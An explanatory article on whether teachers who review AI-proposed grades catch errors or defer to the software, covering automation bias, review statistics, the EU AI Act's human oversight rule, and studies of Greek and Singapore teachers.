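# Teachers checking AI grades: does review build appropriate trust or complacency?

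## What it means to check an AI grade, and how good checking is measured

In AI-assisted grading, software proposes marks for students' work and a teacher approves or changes them. Software that scores essays has existed for decades, but older systems usually needed a large set of human-marked answers to a question before they could score new ones. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work from the question, the marking criteria and the student's answer, so a teacher can now get a score and a written comment for every student in a class within minutes. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024), a white paper by testing specialists, makes the usual case for automated scoring, that students get faster, more consistent feedback and teachers save time. It also lists automation bias, the habit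 of following a machine's suggestion too readily, among the significant challenges.

In a 2025 survey by Jisc, the UK's digital agency for colleges and universities, 37% of respondents from further education reported using AI for assessment, up from 28% a year earlier, according to FE News' *The EU AI Act*. Assessment here can include writing practice questions or suggesting feedback, so the share who let AI propose marks that count is probably smaller.

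The usual safeguard is that a teacher can inspect and change each grade the software proposes. She may rely on it where it is right and correct it where it is wrong, or she may come to approve whatever it proposes. Looking closely at a single grade first helps to tell these two behaviors apart.

### From the student's answer to the returned grade

Grading starts with a rubric, the list of things an answer must contain to earn marks. Suppose a biology teacher asks why a seedling kept in the dark for three days loses dry mass. Her rubric has one mark for each of four points: photosynthesis stops without light, respiration continues, respiration uses up stored sugar or starch, and carbon leaves the plant as carbon dioxide. A student writes, "It can't make food with no light but it still has to burn the food it saved, so it gets lighter."

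The grading software sends the question, the rubric and the answer to a language model, which returns a score, called the AI grade, and often a reason for it. For example, the model might propose 2 out of 4 because the answer covers photosynthesis and stored food but does not mention respiration or carbon dioxide. The teacher keeps the AI grade or replaces it with a different one (an override), and the student receives the final score.

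An override is probably right in this case. The reason is literally true, since the student never wrote the word "respiration", but "burn the food it saved" describes respiration in plain words, and many biology teachers would give a third mark for it. A teacher can see this problem only by going back to the student's sentence. Review, or audit, means checking the AI grade against the student's work before the grade counts. Passive acceptance means letting the grade stand without that check, even if the teacher spends a long time looking at the screen. The reason is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model generates it as more text, which may not describe how the model arrived at the number.

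Calling the 2 "wrong" assumes there is a right answer. Researchers choose a reference mark, which they treat as correct and use to score both the AI and the teacher. It might come from a panel of experienced markers or from the average of several people's marks. Experienced markers disagree with each other, especially about essays, so some of the errors researchers count against the AI, and some they count against teachers, will be ordinary disagreement.

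Schools can involve the teacher at different points in grading. Under automatic return, the AI grade goes straight to the student, and the teacher sees it afterwards, if at all. Under one-click approval, the teacher releases the grades by pressing a button, perhaps once for the whole class. If she opens none of the answers, students receive the same grades as under automatic return, but with her approval attached. In review with the reason shown, she sees the answer, the AI grade and the reason for it together, and compares them before deciding. In independent marking, she reads the answer and records her own mark before seeing the AI grade, then settles any difference.

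Independent marking takes the most time, because the teacher does all the marking she would have done without the software, but the AI grade cannot have influenced her judgement. Review with the reason shown is more likely to save time, but an outsider will find it hard to tell from one-click approval. A log can record that a teacher opened an answer and kept the grade, but not whether she weighed the answer or glanced at it. A school that believes it is running review may therefore be running one-click approval in practice.

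### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is what a person believes or says about a system's reliability, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, so in grading it is measured by how many AI grades a teacher keeps or overrides. A teacher may tell an interviewer that she distrusts AI grading and still keep nearly every grade when she has ninety answers left to check. A survey of teachers' opinions is therefore poor evidence of how they mark.

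Appropriate reliance means accepting AI grades that are right and overriding those that are wrong. A teacher can do this without much trust in the system, for example by checking every grade and changing only the mistakes.

Complacency means checking a system less because one assumes it is working. A complacent teacher would not reread the seedling answer. Automation bias means following a wrong automated suggestion despite available evidence against it. A teacher with this bias might read the answer, notice the phrase about burning food, and keep the 2 anyway because she assumes the software applied the rubric properly. Complacency can lead to automation bias, since a teacher who has stopped looking will miss the evidence against a grade, but a teacher who looks carefully can still defer to the software.

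Anchoring happens when a number someone has already seen pulls their own judgment toward it. For example, a teacher who sees an AI grade of 2 might decide it is too low and raise it to 2.5, though she would have given a 3 if she hadn't seen the AI's grade. A colleague's grade of 2 could have the same effect, so anchoring alone doesn't show that teachers defer more to AI than to people.

The remedy depends on which of these is happening. More time might help a teacher who has stopped reading the answers, but it would help less if she reads them and still defers to the AI. Hiding the AI grade until she has written down her own mark keeps it from anchoring her initial mark, but takes up the time that the software was meant to save.

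### Why the acceptance rate settles so little

The easiest figure to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of AI grades that teachers keep. A high rate could mean that teachers are rubber-stamping grades or that the software is good, though people tend to assume one or the other.

Two teachers can accept the same share of AI grades and get very different results. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 AI grades are right, and that each teacher accepts 950 and changes 50, an acceptance rate of 95%. The first teacher corrects the 50 wrong grades, so her reliance is perfect and every student gets the right grade. The second picks 50 grades at random to change. She will fix two or three wrong grades and spoil 47 or 48 right ones, leaving about 95 students with a wrong grade, compared with 50 if she had changed nothing.

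If an AI gets 800 of 1,000 grades right and a teacher accepts 950, at least 150 of the accepted grades are wrong. An acceptance rate therefore means little without the AI's error rate, and even together the two rates don't show whether the grades the teacher changed were the wrong ones. Measuring that requires sorting every decision by whether the AI grade matched the reference mark and whether the teacher kept it.

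| | Teacher keeps the AI grade | Teacher changes the AI grade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI grade is right** | right grade kept | right grade spoiled |
| **AI grade is wrong** | wrong grade missed | wrong grade caught |

The table can be summarised by two proportions, sensitivity and specificity, which take their names from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of wrong AI grades that the teacher changes, or caught ÷ (caught + missed). Specificity is the share of right AI grades that the teacher keeps, or kept ÷ (kept + spoiled). A teacher who accepts every AI grade has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero, and one who changes every grade has the reverse.

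The acceptance rate alone doesn't measure how well a teacher catches wrong grades. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the teacher accepts 95% of its grades, sensitivity could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, while specificity must be between about 94.7% and 100%. Right grades so outnumber wrong ones that the teacher's handling of the wrong ones barely affects the acceptance rate.

Filling in the table takes more work than counting clicks, because researchers need a reference mark for each answer as well as the teacher's decision. Researchers have done this in a study of fourteen teachers in Singapore. In an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece, some wrong grades remained after the teachers checked them.

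### When review reduces errors

The likelihood ratio (LR) of an override combines the other two numbers and equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). It measures how many times more likely the teacher is to change a wrong grade than a right one, and so how strongly an override signals that the AI was wrong. For the teacher who picks grades to change at random, the LR is 1, and her overrides don't indicate whether the AI was wrong. For a teacher who changes 60% of wrong grades and 5% of right ones, it is 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12.

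With the LR it is possible to work out when review beats returning the AI grades unread. Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of its grades that are wrong. Assume for now that whenever the teacher overrides a wrong grade she replaces it with the right one. Errors after review then come from two places. Some are wrong grades that she missed, which make up e(1 − sensitivity) of the total. The others are right grades that she spoiled, which make up (1 − e)(1 − specificity). So

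errors after review = e(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − e)(1 − specificity).

Without review the errors are simply e. Review helps only if the sum is smaller than e. Subtracting e(1 − sensitivity) from both sides leaves the condition that

(1 − e)(1 − specificity) < e × sensitivity,

which means that the teacher must spoil fewer grades than she fixes. Dividing both sides by (1 − e) and by sensitivity gives

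e/(1 − e) > (1 − specificity)/sensitivity = 1/LR,

and solving for e gives the break-even point:

e > 1/(1 + LR).

Before review, the odds that an AI grade is wrong are e/(1 − e). Multiplying these odds by the LR gives the odds that a grade the teacher overrides was wrong. Review reduces errors exactly when the second odds are better than even, that is, when more than half of the teacher's overrides are of wrong grades.

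The teacher with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% has a break-even point of 1/13, or about 7.7%. The invented numbers below show how her checking affects 1,000 grades from three AI systems of different quality.

| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Wrong grades fixed | Right grades spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
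| 4% | 40 | 24 | 48 | 64 |

With the worst system, she removes a net 80 errors. With the middling one, she removes only 15, because she makes almost as many right grades wrong as she corrects. With the best system, she adds 24, because only a third of her 72 overrides fall on wrong grades. She is equally careful in every row, but a better system leaves her fewer mistakes to find and more right grades to change by mistake. To remove more errors than she adds with the best system at the same sensitivity, she would have to change fewer than 2.5% of the right grades, half the share she changes now.

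Accepting every AI grade can produce fewer errors than reviewing them. A teacher who accepts all 1,000 grades from the best system returns 40 wrong ones, while the colleague who checked returns 64. Complacency is still unsafe, because the first teacher would also accept the grades if the system were wrong 20% of the time, and she would have no way of noticing. Whether teachers checked the grades and whether the grades improved therefore need separate evidence.

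Assuming that every override of a wrong grade corrects it makes review look more effective than it is. A teacher may see that the seedling answer deserves more than 2 and then give it 4, which is still wrong. If only three in four of her overrides of wrong grades match the reference mark, then with the 10% system she corrects 45 grades and spoils 45, so the number of wrong grades stays at 100. Multiplying the LR by the share of these overrides that match the reference mark accounts for this in the formula. Anchoring makes the problem worse, since an anchored teacher moves the grade in the right direction but not far enough.

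However, the table counts every error equally, which can make review look worse than it is. Suppose each mistake she catches in the 4% system is three marks off, and each one she introduces is one mark off. She then removes 72 marks of error and adds 48, so the total error falls even though more students have a wrong grade than before. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the grade is used, since one mark hardly matters on a homework exercise but matters a great deal at a pass boundary.

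The formula also holds sensitivity and specificity fixed while the AI's error rate changes, but in real teachers they may change too. A teacher who has found no mistakes in the last fifty answers has some reason to check the next one less carefully, so sensitivity could well fall as the software improves. One possible solution is to send teachers only the grades the model is least confident about. If the model's confidence is a fair guide to its mistakes, the error rate among the grades they check will be higher.

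The break-even point compares review with returning the AI's grades automatically, but a head teacher may care more about how review compares with the teacher marking alone. If the same teacher would have got 70 of the 1,000 grades wrong on her own, then the 85 errors left after she reviews the 10% system are fewer than the AI's but more than she would have made herself. A study can therefore find that review works on one comparison and fails on the other, with the same teachers and the same answers.

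### The oversight rule in the EU AI Act

The quality of this checking is also a legal matter in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, and Annex III lists many of the uses that qualify. Point 3(b) of the annex, reproduced in Limante's (2026) lecture slides on AI in education, covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", including when a school uses the results to steer a student's learning.

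A grading tool remains in the high-risk class even when a teacher has the final say. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page includes systems that evaluate work by "proposing grades" for tests, quizzes and exams that count towards a final evaluation. It exempts calculators that only average marks, and tools that check grades instructors have already given and flag departures from their usual pattern for a human assessor. The general exception, as quoted in Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

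Under the law, too, it matters whether the software's opinion arrives before or after the teacher has formed her own. Independent marking is not necessarily exempt, however, because the exempt tool looks for patterns in past marking, while software acting as a second marker scores each student's answer and may lead the teacher to change her mind. The Commission's guidelines on such borderline cases were also not final in the summer of 2026. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July.

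Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output or decide not to use the system at all. They must also be enabled to keep in mind that people may slip into "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. This definition is broader than following a wrong suggestion against the evidence, since it would also cover complacency.

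These duties concern what the overseer is able to do. The article does not require a teacher to open every answer, and it sets no minimum sensitivity. Grading software with an edit button, clear documentation and a warning about over-reliance could satisfy much of the list even if teachers approve whole classes with one click, although a regulator might still object that such oversight is not effective. The article does not require a second person to confirm a grade, whereas for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

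*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises how the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, the organisations that use a system. It argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a school, the context would include how many answers a teacher has to review and how long she has for each, which a software company does not control. The Act does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which a school could read as a duty to give teachers enough time. Panagopoulou, Parpoula and Karpouzis (2025), in *Legal perspectives on AI and the right to digital literacy in education*, consider both explainability and "meaningful human oversight" necessary where AI evaluates students. Explainability cannot replace oversight because a grade can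 be wrong even when its explanation is clear and accurate, as with the seedling answer, which was graded too low.

None of the high-risk requirements binds grading software yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 (amended Article 113, EUR-Lex). According to the new law's recitals, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The law also weakens a duty relevant to teachers' training. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development.

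The requirements apply to software already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030.

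## 1,339 Greek teachers asked to correct a wrong grade

A teacher may accept an AI grade because an AI produced it, or because any grade already on the page would influence her. To separate these effects, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade attached. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an algorithmic grading system had. When the grade was too low, teachers who thought it came from an algorithm corrected it less. But under both labels, the average teacher left a large part of the error in place.

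The researchers, not a language model, chose the grades. They varied only the source they named, so the experiment measures how teachers respond when they believe an AI gave a grade.

### Four versions of the exercise

The team recruited teachers through official school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. All the teachers worked in regular day schools. Each one first graded a sample exercise in her own field, so the researchers could measure how lenient she was before she saw anyone else's grade. The survey software then assigned her at random to one of four scenarios.

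In every scenario, the teacher saw a student's exercise in her own subject (mathematics, science, Ancient Greek or Modern Greek). The answer had five parts, and a list showed whether each was correct. The answer also came with a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh scenario, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient scenario, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. In each scenario, about half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an algorithm had. The teacher then entered the grade she thought the work deserved.

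The researchers scored each teacher by what they call the grading fairness gap, the distance between her grade and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|.

If a teacher changes the 5 to a 6, her gap in the harsh scenario is |6 − 8| = 2, so she has removed one of the three points of error. In the lenient scenario her gap is |6 − 2| = 4, so she has made the grade worse. A teacher who keeps the 5 has a gap of 3 in either scenario.

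Three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist helped to write the exercises. The team also asked ChatGPT-4o to grade them and judged that its mistakes resembled the ones in the survey. Other researchers have found a similar pattern in essay marking, with models pulling grades towards the middle. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports that when a group uploaded 50 undergraduate bioscience essays to two versions of ChatGPT, weak essays tended to get higher marks than human markers had given, and strong ones lower marks. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною* reports that a Cambridge-led team found the same tendency in newer models, including GPT-5.4, on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. In that study, the models typically marked an essay only a few points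 lower when a person had given it 75 out of 100. An error of three points in ten is much larger and should be easier to notice.

### What the AI label changed

The label made a measurable difference only when the suggested grade was too low.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) | p | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
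| Harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.200 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) | 0.003 | 677 |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) | 0.685 | 662 |

The news site Silicon Canals noticed that some of these figures differ slightly between the paper's text and its table. The figures above come from the table, and the differences don't affect the conclusions.

The headline figure in the paper and in the press is that the gap for harsh grades was 22% larger under the AI label. It comes from dividing the adjusted difference, 0.300, by the average gap under the human label, 1.384. The raw averages differ by 0.200, or about 14%. Randomly assigned groups of a few hundred teachers still differ somewhat by chance, and the researchers used regression to correct for this. Adjusting for teachers' subjects and counties raised the difference to 0.264, and also adjusting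 for age, education, experience, leniency on the sample exercise and a few other characteristics raised it to 0.300. This is a reasonable method, but the interval around the adjusted estimate runs from about 8% to 36%, so the 22% is a rough figure.

An average gap also doesn't show how many teachers corrected the grade. *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's account of the research, says the AI label substantially reduced the likelihood of correction. The averages are consistent with that. If every teacher in the harsh scenario either left the 5 or gave the full 8, then about 46% left it under the human label and 53% under the AI label. But the averages would be the same if every teacher raised the grade, to about 6.6 when a colleague had given the 5 and about 6.4 when an algorithm had. In that case, all of them would have overridden the AI, and the label would have lowered the student's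 grade by a fifth of a point. The truth is probably a mixture of the two. The team's anonymised data is in a public archive, so other researchers can count the unchanged grades.

The p-values for harsh grades (p = 0.003) and lenient grades (p = 0.685) do not establish that the AI label's effect differs between them. The estimate for lenient grades is imprecise, and its interval includes +0.300, the estimated effect for harsh grades. On these figures alone, teachers could defer equally to AI grades in both directions. Goulas and colleagues provide better evidence of an asymmetry in a model that analyses both scenarios together, where the AI label's effect on the gap differed significantly between them.

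Even if the asymmetry is real, it may not show that teachers defer more to an algorithm when it is harsh. They may simply grade a bit more strictly when they think an algorithm has already graded the work. That would widen the gap from the fair grade in the harsh scenario, where the fair grade is 8, and narrow it in the lenient scenario, where the fair grade is 2. The table shows this pattern. Assuming that few teachers went beyond the fair grade, the average grade was a little lower under the AI label in both scenarios, by 0.2 points in one and 0.1 in the other. The interval for lenient grades is wide enough to include a drop of 0.3. If this explanation is right, the harm to strong students comes from a general shift towards lower grades.

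The experiment's public registration doesn't help to choose between these readings. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, planned to compare two groups of 300 teachers, one with a human first grader and one with an AI, and to measure how close teachers' grades came to the first grader's. The public part of the plan doesn't mention separating harsh from lenient errors or measuring the fairness gap. For grades between the suggested one and the fair one, a point closer to the suggested grade is a point further from the fair grade, so averaging the two adjusted estimates, weighted by the number of teachers, gives a rough answer to the registered question. Grades came about 0.1 points closer to the first grader's under the AI label, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Because the published effect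 depends on separating the two scenarios, a second experiment with the asymmetry as its stated prediction would be more useful than the p-value of 0.003 suggests.

### Far from the fair grade under either label

Teachers who reviewed a harsh grade attributed to a colleague ended up 1.384 points from the fair grade on average, even though they had a list showing that four of the five parts were correct and no algorithm to defer to. That gap is more than four times the adjusted effect of the AI label.

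Since the suggested grade was always three points off, the gap can also be read as the share of the error that teachers removed. They removed the most, 54%, when the grade was harsh and labelled as human, which still left nearly half of the error. For harsh grades labelled as AI, they removed 47%. For lenient grades, they removed 36% under the human label and 40% under the AI label.

Anchoring, the pull of a number already seen, is the most likely reason. It doesn't require AI, so most of this error would presumably remain if a school replaced its grading software with a human first marker. Having teachers mark the work before they see another grade would do more to prevent it.

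The experiment can't measure the anchoring exactly, because every teacher saw a suggested grade of 5. Some teachers might have given something other than 8 or 2 even without the suggestion, because they thought the single wrong part was the most important one or wanted to give a weak student some credit for trying. The effect of the label held when Goulas and colleagues moved the fair grade up or down by one point, which supports the comparison between labels but doesn't establish what teachers would have given without the 5.

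Generosity probably accounts for part of the larger gap in the lenient scenario. Teachers tended to raise grades, which, as Silicon Canals points out, brings a grade closer to 8 in the harsh scenario but further from 2 in the lenient one. In the harsh scenario, though, generosity strengthens the case for anchoring, because the average grade stayed well below 8 even with both the list of correct parts and the teachers' kindness pushing it up. Inattention may also have contributed, since the median teacher finished the 21-question survey in 7.2 minutes and no real student was waiting for the result.

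### Which teachers deferred most

For harsh grades, the effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers under 51 (0.463 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.486). It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. No group showed a detectable effect for lenient grades.

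The evidence is weaker than Monash Business School implied when it used these results to warn that the people pushing AI forward in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". An effect can be significant among younger teachers and not among older ones even if the two groups don't reliably differ, particularly when each estimate uses only part of the sample. Goulas and colleagues note that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age, and advise caution. The results do count against the hope that teachers who know the technology well will be noticeably better at resisting it.

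The result for humanities teachers is especially hard to interpret. The authors suggest that people rely more on algorithms when the marking criteria are ambiguous. But in this survey, humanities and mathematics teachers got the same kind of list, with every part already marked right or wrong. Teachers also graded exercises in their own subjects, so the difference might come from the exercises. If habit explains it, humanities teachers may have learned from years of marking essays that a second marker's opinion deserves some weight, and applied this to a task where it didn't.

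The teachers in the sample were 49 years old on average, compared with 40 for Greek schoolteachers generally, and 8% had a doctorate, compared with about 2%. If younger teachers and highly educated teachers do defer more, these two differences would push the overall estimate in opposite directions.

### What the teachers said about AI

At the end of the survey, nearly half the teachers (48%) said they used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly to prepare lessons, while 26% said they had never tried them. They were much less keen on AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on whether they would let it do so, and −1.33 on whether that would be ethically acceptable. Only 16% actively encouraged colleagues to use AI.

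Megalokonomou calls the contrast between these answers and the teachers' grading the study's most surprising finding. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way," she told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. From the survey answers alone, a head teacher might have expected her staff to question AI grades.

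But this contrast is between averages, so it doesn't show that the teachers who distrusted AI were the ones who deferred to it. Opinions varied widely, with standard deviations of around three points on each question, so many teachers were happy to let AI grade even though the average opinion was slightly negative. Those teachers may account for much of the effect. Testing this would require comparing the effect of the AI label on sceptical and enthusiastic teachers, preferably using opinions collected before they saw the suggested grade.

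The survey ended with an open question, and some teachers used it to explain their doubts. About three in four of these comments raised moral or ethical concerns, mainly that AI can't take account of a student's circumstances. "Can AI perceive special circumstances, such as a student's absence due to illness," one teacher asked. Another wrote that learning difficulties affect grading. A third teacher described the problem of grading a girl from Egypt whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. The other quarter of the comments concerned technical limits. One teacher, for example, thought AI was "fair and accurate in science subjects" but not good at grading in the humanities.

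The experiment gave these teachers no chance to do the kind of review they described, because it told them nothing about the student's health, family or history in the classroom. Most of the circumstances they mentioned are reasons to raise a grade, so a teacher who knew the student might have been quicker to correct an unfairly low grade, but just as ready to raise one that was already too high. A teacher who believes that a grade should reflect a child's situation also wouldn't base it only on the student getting four parts out of five correct, so some of what the researchers count as error could be a different view of what grades are for.

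### Does perceived competence explain the result?

After grading, each teacher rated the first grader from −5 to +5 on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues use these ratings to argue that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they see the algorithm as competent and accountable. Their evidence comes from a mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate factor. For ability, that part of the effect is the product of two numbers:

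indirect effect = a × b,

where a is the change in ability ratings that the AI label produces, and b is the change in the gap that goes with a one-point higher ability rating under the same label. For harsh grades the indirect effect through ability is +0.218, which is 73% of the total effect of 0.300. The authors' interpretation is that the AI label raised perceived ability (a is positive) and that teachers who saw more ability corrected less (b is positive).

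However, the authors also report that teachers rated human graders higher on ability than algorithms in both scenarios. If so, a is negative, and the product of a and b can be positive only if b is negative too. That would mean teachers who thought more highly of the first grader ended up closer to the fair grade, which is the opposite of the published explanation. The explanation could still hold if the statistical adjustments reversed the difference in ratings, but that is unlikely because a computer assigned the labels at random.

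| | Effect of AI label on ability rating (a) | Link between ability rating and gap (b) | Indirect effect (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, as the authors explain it | + | + | + |
| Harsh, as the reported ratings imply | − | − | + |
| Lenient | − | + | − |

Both implied patterns could arise simply because some teachers are generous with numbers. A generous teacher gives the student a higher grade and the first grader higher ratings. In the harsh scenario, her higher grade is closer to 8, so high ratings go with a small gap. In the lenient scenario, it is further from 2, so high ratings go with a large gap. These patterns match the signs of b in the last two rows of the table. The analysis controls for leniency, but it measures leniency from one sample exercise, which can't capture all of it. Generosity is only a possible explanation, but it doesn't require teachers to have thought the algorithm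 more competent than a colleague.

The claim that harshness itself signals competence has a similar problem. The difference in ability ratings between humans and algorithms was smaller in the harsh scenario, but only teachers' ratings of the human colleague changed with the direction of the error. The difference must therefore have narrowed because teachers thought less of a colleague who marked too harshly, not because they gave the algorithm credit for being strict.

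The order of the questions weakens the explanation further. Teachers entered their grade first and rated the grader afterwards, so that the questions about fairness and ability couldn't influence the grade. But this means the grading may have influenced the ratings. As Silicon Canals notes, a teacher who has just let a grade stand has a reason to think well of whoever gave it. The estimated shares of the effect, 73% for ability and 47% for responsibility, also add up to 120%, because the two ratings overlap and each calculation includes some of the other. The authors describe the mediation results as suggestive.

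This matters for what schools should do, but not for the main finding about harsh grades, which rests on random assignment and doesn't depend on the teachers' answers about ability. The authors recommend designing grading tools to signal competence and accountability, so that teachers examine AI grades as critically as human ones. If their explanation were right, making a tool seem more competent would lead teachers to correct its harsh grades even less. If it is wrong, the effect is not yet known. The further research they propose would be a better basis for advice. It would vary the system's record of accuracy or the quality of its explanations and test whether teachers override it more.

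### What the comparison leaves out

All 1,339 teachers could replace the suggested grade, and all had to enter their own. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of review and has no group that accepted grades passively, so it can't show whether review is better or worse than automatic return. In the harsh scenario, automatic return would have left every student three points short, while review left the average student about a point and a half short. By that comparison, review helped a good deal, even when the suggested grade was labelled as the AI's. But the researchers had made every suggested grade badly wrong, which is when review can help most.

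The experiment also can't show whether teachers rely on AI appropriately, because the AI never suggested a correct grade. A teacher who distrusted every suggestion and recalculated the grade would have done perfectly, and so would one who habitually overrode the AI but happened to choose the right grade. It is therefore impossible to calculate the specificity of these teachers' overrides, or how strongly an override signals that the AI was wrong.

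The task differed from real grading in ways that could make teachers look better or worse than they are at work. Someone had already assessed each part of the answer, so teachers only had to add up the points. They also had to type a grade whether or not they agreed with the 5, whereas most software makes it easiest to leave the AI grade alone. They would probably correct less if they had a pile of unmarked essays and a single button to approve the AI grades. But they saw only one suggested grade, and teachers who use a system for a term might learn that it is too hard on good answers. The survey also gave no reason for the 5. A reason might have persuaded more teachers to keep the grade or exposed the mistake. The authors acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could change the result in either direction.

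### The follow-up trials

The team has registered an experiment that would fill several of these gaps, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025; trial AEARCTR-0016662). Teachers would grade several short pieces of student work under three conditions: with no AI suggestion, with an AI grade, and with an AI grade plus some context about the task or rubric and a one-sentence reason. For some of the pieces, the researchers would vary whether the AI grade is accurate. They hope to recruit 1,500 teachers for a survey of about nine minutes.

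The condition without AI would show what grades teachers give when they see no suggestion, and so how much of the distance from the fair grade is due to anchoring. Including right and wrong suggestions would let the team measure how often teachers correct mistakes and how often they make good grades worse. They also plan to measure trust, workload and how much teachers' grades vary. The third condition adds both context and a reason, so if it improves grading, the trial won't show which of the two helped. The registration is also unclear about the unit of assignment. It describes drawing a new condition for each piece of work, but lists individual teachers as the unit, with 500 in each condition. If each teacher grades under all three conditions, the team could compare her grades across them, but suspicions from one piece of work may affect how she grades the next.

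The registered plan was to finish collecting grades in November 2025 and end the trial in January 2026. As of March 2026, the registry still listed the trial as in development and had no results. Monash's account of the team's work in August 2026 mentions no results either.

A larger trial is also under way, or may have finished. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to give 3,000 teachers one authentic handwritten script each between January and July 2026. A third would grade without AI, a third with an untrained chatbot, and a third with a trained assistant that gives either fair or harsh guidance. The researchers also vary the student's name to test whether AI support reduces or increases bias between students. Comparing the harsh assistant with no AI would show how far harsh advice lowers grades on real work. The plan includes no lenient assistant,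 so the trial can't test whether teachers resist generous AI advice more than strict AI advice. The registry had no results as of April 2026.

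## Fourteen Singapore teachers thinking aloud over AI marks

Every suggested grade in the Greek experiment was wrong, so it measured how well teachers correct wrong grades but not how often they change correct ones. *Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) measured both by showing fourteen primary mathematics teachers in Singapore a mix of right and wrong AI grades, with reasons, and recording which ones each teacher kept. When the software gave its reasons step by step and labelled a grade "High confidence", the teachers kept 95% of the right grades but changed only 57% of the wrong ones.

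### How the grader works

Geniebook, a Singapore education company, funded the study, and two of the three authors work there. To design the grader, TC-MAG, the team first held a workshop where five teachers marked an unfamiliar question while thinking aloud. The teachers recalled the marking guidelines that applied, turned them into a rubric, marked separately and then settled their disagreements.

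TC-MAG follows the same routine with a chain of prompts to o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. One prompt picks out the relevant guidelines, and another writes a rubric from the model solution. Two more mark the student's answer independently. If they differ on any part of it, an arbitration prompt chooses between them and cites the rubric step or guideline it relied on. A final prompt reviews all of this and labels the grade High or Low confidence, with instructions to choose Low if any credible doubt remains.

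The team tested TC-MAG on 2,000 typed answers from primary school students. To set the reference marks, two teachers marked each answer independently and a senior teacher verified the result. TC-MAG's grade matched the reference mark for 98.4% of answers to one-mark questions, 93.0% for two marks, 86.4% for three and 84.0% for four. (An appendix gives 88.9% for two-mark questions, but 93.0% fits the combined results.) Nearly all of its wrong grades were off by one mark.

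### Thirty-two answers in half an hour

The fourteen teachers worked for Geniebook and had twelve years' experience on average. They began with eight practice answers, recording their own mark for each before seeing the AI grade. Two of the eight AI grades were wrong, and the researchers revealed the reference marks afterwards, so every teacher knew the system made mistakes. The researchers also told them how accurate the system was on questions of each size.

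In the main task, each teacher worked through 32 new answers in two blocks of 16, with 15 minutes per block, or just under a minute per answer. For each answer, she saw the question and the student's work and chose to mark it herself or use the AI. If she marked it herself, she never saw the AI's grade. If she used the AI, she saw its grade, reason and confidence label, and could accept the grade or enter her own.

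In one block, teachers saw the reason for the mark as steps, which included the guideline, the rubric and an explanation of the marks for each part of the answer. In the other block, they saw a summary of the same material, which o3 had written and a senior teacher had checked. For example, TC-MAG gave 3 out of 4 to a student who answered a question about two people's savings with "100" and left out the dollar sign. The steps listed each intermediate value the student had found and then the missing unit, with the rubric underneath. The summary covered all of this in two sentences. Some teachers saw the steps first, and others saw the summaries first.

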